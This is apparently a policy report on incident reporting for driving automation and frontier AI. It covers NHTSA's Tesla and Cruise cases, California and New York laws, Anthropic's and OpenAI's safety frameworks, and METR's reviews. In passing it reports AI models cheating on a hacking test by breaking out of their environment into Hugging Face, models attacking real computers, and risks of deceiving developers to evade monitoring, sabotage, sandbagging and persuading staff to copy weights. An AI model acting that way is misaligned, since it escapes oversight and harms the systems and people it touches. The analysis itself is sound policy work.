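Tesla has advertised its driving software as having "85% less crashes". In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office questioned the data behind this figure, which is based on a method that Tesla had revised. A federal rule requiring companies to report mileage by road type would help outsiders check such claims. In its own Tesla investigation, NHTSA studied how individual crashes happened instead of relying on crash rates.

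### From crash reports to the Tesla recall

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021. The agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) traces the investigation to eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The reporting order had come six weeks before the investigation but did not prompt it. Investigators later removed one of the eleven crashes and added six others. They learned of one of those six through the order and two by questioning Tesla directly.

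In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Most of the drivers had still passed Autopilot's attention check, which detected hands on the steering wheel. This suggested a problem with the check, since a driver could pass it without watching the road. NHTSA considers foreseeable misuse a possible defect, so driver error did not rule out a defect in Tesla's system.

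The order became more useful as the investigation grew. By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes, 510 of which came from reports filed under the order during the previous year. It set aside 377 of the 956 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In the largest remaining group, 211 Teslas had run into something in front of them. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

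Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. They concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers attentive enough. The 510 reported crashes supported this conclusion, but investigators had seen the pattern before most of those reports arrived.

NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla filed a recall on 12 December, 28 months after the investigation opened. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, which Tesla could fix by sending new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% had received it by January 2026.

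NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 because of the recall, and opened another the same day to check whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars with the new software, most of which the agency learned of through the order. Owners had to turn on part of the fix themselves, and drivers could easily turn it off again. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy".

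The crash reports allowed the agency to open its second investigation only 19 weeks after the recall. They were more useful for checking a known problem than for finding it. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening that investigation.

How long oversight took to cover Autopilot crashes depends on which rule is counted. A Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016. The duty to report such crashes began about 62 months later, and the recall came 91 months after the death. Tesla was legally required to recall defective cars throughout that period, so the law already covered the harm, but NHTSA had closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect.

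### What Cruise left out of its reports

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its report with NHTSA on time the next day, but neither that report nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. In early November, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responds to a collision.

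The penalties for the reports took much longer. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for better reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The state commission that licenses robotaxi services had already fined it $112,500. These sums were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

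The case shows why the form's free-text narrative matters. The form has set fields for facts such as the damage and the car's movement before the crash, but a car driving off with someone underneath it was not a familiar type of accident, so the natural place to describe it was the narrative. That is also where a company has the most freedom to choose what to include. NHTSA could find the omission because there was a video. An AI developer's records of what its agent did would let a regulator find similar omissions, if the regulator can obtain them.

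### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents much more broadly than California's law does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended act follows California's law closely.

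| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

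SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

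A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

An incident report does not change any of these definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could bring more companies under the law without adding to the kinds of events they must report. Any change would still require the legislature to pass an amendment.

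Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports. Lawmakers could use it to spot gaps in the definition, but it will mostly describe events that the definition already covers.

In December 2025, the president signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI separately. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requested draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both acts stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

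### Whether the summer 2026 break-ins had to be reported

California's law was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and when Anthropic found three similar incidents in its own test records. It applies to these incidents only if the models exceeded the computing threshold. Developers may report incidents involving smaller models but do not have to.

Three of the four definitions almost certainly do not fit, which leaves the one on deception of the developer. There were no known deaths or injuries, which rules out the definitions on stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage seems to have been far below the level of a catastrophe.

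OpenAI's case is the closer of the two. Its models were trying to cheat on a test, which a regulator could describe as deceiving the people running it. The exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because the company was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it. But getting out of a badly secured test environment is not necessarily deception, and a test is not obviously one of the "controls" the law refers to. Someone would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

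Anthropic said its incidents came from a misunderstanding with a testing partner. If so, its models may have attacked real computers without trying to mislead anyone, and the definition would not cover the incidents.

New York's act was not yet in force, but it would probably have led to the same answers with a shorter deadline. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have fitted both cases much better. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

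The public does not know whether either company sent California a report. Such reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can find out only if the company or a later investigation reveals it. Both companies deserve credit for telling the public about their incidents, but a reporting law should not depend on companies doing so. Their announcements also gave other developers no rule to follow.

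The law's narrow definitions probably excluded the best-known AI safety incidents of its first year, but there is a case for them. An agent that runs thousands of tasks a day will often do something its user did not ask for, and most of these errors are harmless. A small state office could not read a report on each one. Matching California's wording also means that companies don't have to apply two tests to the same event.

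### What a list of known harms leaves out

NHTSA's order has the same weakness, because companies have to report only crashes. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas over traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), only 14 of the agency's 58 reports involved crashes, so a system that relied on crash reports alone would have missed the other 44.

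In another example, NHTSA began checking in November 2026 whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from illegally passing school buses. CBT News reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone has not crashed, but the next one to do so might hit a child.

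NHTSA noticed these problems because it does not depend on the order. Anyone can complain to its hotline, and the agency can investigate any defect, whether or not a company had to report it. The order quotes a 1977 court ruling that the agency should prevent serious injuries instead of waiting for them. California also accepts reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, and its emergency office cannot order a developer to recall a model.

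A harm can also go unreported because the company that has to report it never hears about it. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner mentions that the system was on. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents. One company may train the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may run the agent, so rules that rely on the first company's disclosures can miss what happens later. Requiring the companies that run agents to report incidents would help, though it would affect many more firms than the current state laws do.

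### Making reports lead to a review

The simplest improvement would be an open category for any event that the developer did not expect and that could plausibly have caused serious harm. The FDA has a similar rule for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not leave an escaped agent out of its reports just because nobody was hurt.

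Aviation goes further to encourage reports of near misses. Since 1976, US pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation law. The aviation regulator normally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person responsible reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system works partly because pilots who don't fear punishment have little reason to hide a problem. An AI company would still fear bad publicity and lawsuits, and might use a report to avoid a penalty it deserved. Confidential reporting may therefore suit the company's engineers better than the company.

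Neither idea forces a regulator to act on what it receives. Schrepel's proposal is meant to solve this by requiring lawmakers to revise a law once the number of incidents passes a set level. The fifth Tesla crash at an emergency scene on NHTSA's list happened in July 2020. A similar rule requiring an investigation after five such crashes would have started one 13 months earlier than NHTSA did, if the agency had known about each crash at the time.

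But somebody would first have had to decide to count crashes at emergency scenes separately, and officials chose that category after they noticed the pattern. A trigger based on existing categories would miss the same risks that the form misses. Basing it on the total number of crashes wouldn't solve this, because it would go off mainly when more people bought the cars.

A trigger based on a simple count would also give companies a reason to report fewer incidents. If a tenth report started a costly review, a developer might decide that a doubtful event was not an incident, or stop looking for such events. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back through its old test runs, so a simple count would put it at a disadvantage to a company that had not checked.

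Conversely, a company that fears a penalty for leaving something out may report everything, including events that have little to do with safety. NHTSA stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash because the duplicates added little information and sometimes confused its staff. Nearly 40% of the crashes in its Tesla review were unclear or had another cause, but an automatic trigger would have counted all of them.

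These objections are weaker if the trigger starts only a public review, without imposing a new duty. A company would then have less to lose from an honest report, and a false alarm would take some staff time. The review could begin when a few reports in the open category resemble each other. Someone would have to read the reports, but no one would have to name the harm in advance. Regulators could discourage under-reporting by inspecting a sample of developers' records, since Cruise's omission came to light only because there was evidence to compare with its report.

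## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic can change it with only a board vote, whereas California's legislature has to pass a bill to change which AI incidents a developer must report. The company published the policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a frontier safety framework, and had issued eight new versions by July 2026. The revisions added the danger of AI speeding up AI research years before Anthropic reported such a speed-up, but they also removed a promise to pause and all references to cyber operations.

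### The if-then design

The 2023 policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability threshold, Anthropic would have matching safeguards ready before going further, and would pause training or release if they weren't ready. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would call for ASL-3, which includes filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protection was in place.

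The early policy concentrated on the dangers of misuse, above all to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and of models that could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. Cyber operations never had a formal threshold, though Anthropic kept them under "active assessment", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

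Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Its staff therefore had to anticipate worse forms of the dangers already on the list, but not necessarily other dangers.

The promise to pause had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

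### Eight revisions in under three years

The table summarises the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with some details of version 3.0 from Williams and Freund.

| Version | Risks and thresholds | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds AI that significantly advances AI development; reaching the self-replication threshold now only prompts more tests | Full assessments at six-month instead of three-month intervals |
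| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds help for state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Adds sabotage by AI; drops radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations; merges the AI research thresholds | Drops the promise to pause; adds a safety roadmap and risk reports |
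| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No change | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Adjusts when Anthropic reports on single models |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold | Fewer staff must see unredacted risk reports |

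Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act and the final regulation of 8 July 2026. It issued the last on the same day as the regulation.

Anthropic loosened some rules after failing to keep them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the interval between assessments, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That reason is plausible and the delay hardly matters, but a company normally can't extend a legal deadline for itself after missing it.

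The change in version 2.2 came eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, Claude Opus 4. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger of weapons came mostly from large numbers of users getting past its filters. Even if this is right, outsiders can't put much trust in a standard that the company relaxes just before first using it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The changelog does not record what the Trust advised on any version. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice, whereas the DEA must give 30 days' notice even of an emergency drug ban.

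### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic explains version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Williams and Freund mention another reason, which is that the old rules gave the company an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could bring very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

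The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace scarce experts in developing a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security against all but the most capable states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

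Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in automating research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. It now starts with looser safeguards and will tighten them if others do well or if it has a clear lead.

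Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One goal it set was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

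Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain how the company chose which risks to assess, how large those risks are after safeguards, and why the benefits justify them. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and reveals an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

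The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and can demand a review even if these conditions aren't met. The Trust had not used that power by the August report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

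### The risks that disappeared

Anthropic gave no reason in version 3.0 for removing radiological and nuclear weapons or the references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic discovered the three break-ins by its own models. A cyber threshold might not have prevented them, but Mowshowitz points out that the August report still left cyber risk out of its core list.

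Anthropic must still assess all three dangers as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, and it keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties. It says the policy itself should stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises. This is a reasonable way to organise the documents, but it also means that the three risks stayed on the EU's list while Anthropic's board could drop them from its own without giving a reason.

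The board can add risks just as easily. In Version 3.0, Anthropic added the risk of sabotage by AI without waiting for a catastrophe. A model with wide access inside an AI company might manipulate how its successors are trained or how staff judge their safety.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz argued in February that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). People may choose an employer or decide which laws to support partly because of such a promise, and they cannot easily reverse those decisions when the company drops the promise.

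Anthropic can answer that the policy always allowed revisions and contained an exception in case competitors were careless. Williams and Freund accept this but say Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct people who believed it. A company that benefits from such a belief is partly responsible for it, even if a footnote contradicts the belief.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop its promise openly and publish more information over the two alternatives they see. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down the risk of each new model. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

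They still worry that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report of high risk will alarm the public less than a pause would. Some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks may also weaken theirs without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could easily have made firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and they note that for now it is assessing itself.

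Their case for candour is persuasive about the pause, since few people outside Anthropic could have forced it to stop. It explains less about why the new binding commitments are so modest. Anthropic could have committed to a fixed safety budget, for example, without falling far behind its competitors.

### How the AI research threshold changed

AI that does AI research is dangerous partly because it could bring on all the other dangers of AI faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic first set a threshold for this ability in October 2024, then split it into two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to produce a case showing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. A model would cross the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically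 accelerate AI progress.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the lower threshold, which its models were approaching, and the duty attached to it, although much of the same analysis can now appear in the risk reports.

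The remaining threshold has two routes. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other route depends on the speed of progress across models, and all of these conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It compares this with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
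- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a large part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. Two years of this would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer would have to achieve in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

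In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second route. Suppose progress without AI would have fallen to half its old speed, but AI tools keep it at the old speed. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but Anthropic no longer counts this as crossing the threshold because progress isn't accelerating overall. The change makes sense if runaway progress is the only danger, but researchers in this case would already depend heavily on AI, which creates another risk because models could hide problems from the people who are supposed to check them.

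### What METR found

The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's first risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but did not think the report showed this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report afterwards, so the outside review was likely to improve the evidence.

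The August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

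The public version was accurate, but a reader would probably have assumed the models were well below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

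METR also published a wider study that day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic without taking payment, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

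Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and had to describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic wanted to remove details that might speed up other developers. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger that the policy addresses. But the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement.

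The terms of METR's access have also varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered another part of the August report and worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made some small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

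### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

Investors were among the first to learn how close Anthropic was to the threshold. On 2 November, the company revised the documents for its planned share sale to warn that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and said it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026).

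On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what current models could do. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

Deciding based on expected progress can help a company act in time. Benchmark scores show how good the last model was, so a company that waits for them may act only after the research has sped up. None of the other mechanisms for extending a rulebook has been triggered by a forecast in quite this way. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see its basis, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic kept out of its study.

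Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and logs of all important AI development work that AI can search for threats. The determination may not even require outside review, because that rule applies to individual models. The day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

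The announcement gives some support to the argument for version 3.0, because under the old policy Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to delay the announcement. But a company can more readily declare that it has crossed a threshold when crossing it requires less of the company, so Anthropic's openness in November is weak evidence that the policy would restrain it when a safeguard was expensive.

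Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November to let its safety and security work keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy has always allowed such a pause but seldom requires one. Pausing releases also does little by itself to slow research inside the company, where the acceleration is happening.

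### Amodei's proposal for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay also proposes five elements for a law on the most capable AI: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and government control over the pace of development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable.

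The proposal follows from Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0. A company that can't be careful alone should want a law that makes its competitors careful too. Williams and Freund had criticised Anthropic in the spring for not pushing hard enough for such a law. California and New York already require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but each company still chooses most of what goes into its framework, and Amodei's proposed law would leave it less choice.

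Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The plan would give the company some advantage. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has begun working with evaluators on its premises, so these duties would be less of a burden for it than for a competitor starting from nothing. A company with thousands of customers and large legal and safety teams can also comply with any detailed law more easily than a new one can.

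On the other hand, the government could use the same law to stop Anthropic's own training runs, an odd thing for a company to seek if it only wants to protect its profits. The company's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Limiting the law to the few companies with the most capable models would address much of the concern about start-ups, but it would do less to address the suspicion that the largest companies want to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

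## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the return of manipulation as a risk

Anthropic removed cyber operations from its safety policy in February 2026 without giving a reason. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its frontier safety framework and explained why. EU rules later brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI covered it in a separate document and set no threshold for it. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a new model might have reached the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity, and paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

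### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and do AI research alone. OpenAI planned to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing a model if any rating was still critical.

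| Level | How persuasive the model's output is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an average person |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI thought a model at the high level could dramatically affect elections, and used such a model as a worked example of when to hold back a release.

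In the proposed tests, staff could compare how far AI-written and human-written articles changed political beliefs, or measure whether a model's appeals raised more money for charity. Other tests concerned OpenAI's own security, such as whether a model could persuade an employee to copy its weights to another location. The company could therefore also use the persuasion category to detect whether a model was able to manipulate the people in charge of it.

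OpenAI said its list of four risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It told its Preparedness team to watch for "unknown unknowns" and argue for new categories in a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, would assess each proposal. OpenAI's leadership would then decide, and the board could overrule the decision. The European Commission, by comparison, has to look for gaps in the AI Act's lists once a year.

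### Five tests for a tracked risk

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies as a tracked category only if it is:

- plausible: there is an identifiable way for the AI capability to lead to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
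- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. In self-improvement, for example, one sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace.

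Research categories are for risks that fail at least one of the tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI studies how the harm might happen and tries to develop ways to measure it. In 2025 these categories included a model's ability to replicate itself, to undermine its safeguards, and to deliberately underperform on evaluations (sandbagging).

OpenAI can move a risk from the research categories to the tracked categories, or back. The Safety Advisory Group receives reviews of the research categories and can recommend a change to the framework when it thinks the evidence is strong enough. OpenAI also reviews the tracked categories "periodically" or after learning something significant. The framework sets no dates for these reviews and gives outsiders no right to demand one. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories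 to the research categories, split model autonomy between the two groups, and removed persuasion from both.

### Whether persuasion fails the tests

OpenAI did not publish a test-by-test assessment of persuasion. There are reasonable arguments on each side.

| Test | For tracking persuasion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A model that could convince almost anyone could extract secrets or commit fraud on a huge scale | A manipulated election causes mass harm only through many later decisions |
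| Measurable | Experiments can compare a model's effect on beliefs and donations with a person's | A change of opinion in an experiment does not show how much damage would follow |
| Severe | Propaganda could help start a war | Most influence campaigns come nowhere near thousands of deaths |
| Net new | In 2021 nobody could cheaply hold skilled personal conversations with millions of people | Propaganda and fraud are very old |
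| Instantaneous or irremediable | An election result is hard to undo | Opinions usually change slowly and can change back |

Persuasion does fairly well on measurability and novelty, and worst on severity and speed. This fits OpenAI's main reason for removing it, which was that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response, such as laws on labelling AI content. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

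Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with ordinary AI persuasion. But his essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that society could not cope with a model at the old critical level of persuasion, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. This objection is strong because the measures OpenAI chose instead have no threshold at which a model becomes too persuasive to release.

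OpenAI could also have made persuasion a research category, since these categories are for risks that do not yet meet the tests. It did this for nuclear weapons even though it said it could not fully study them outside a classified setting. Its reason in that case was their likely severity.

### Why requiring measurement works against unfamiliar risks

Researchers must understand a risk fairly well before they can measure it. They need to know who might cause the harm, which ability of the model would help, and what test result would be alarming. For biological weapons, OpenAI's experts could divide the process into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and write questions about each, but nobody can do this for a kind of harm that people have only just noticed.

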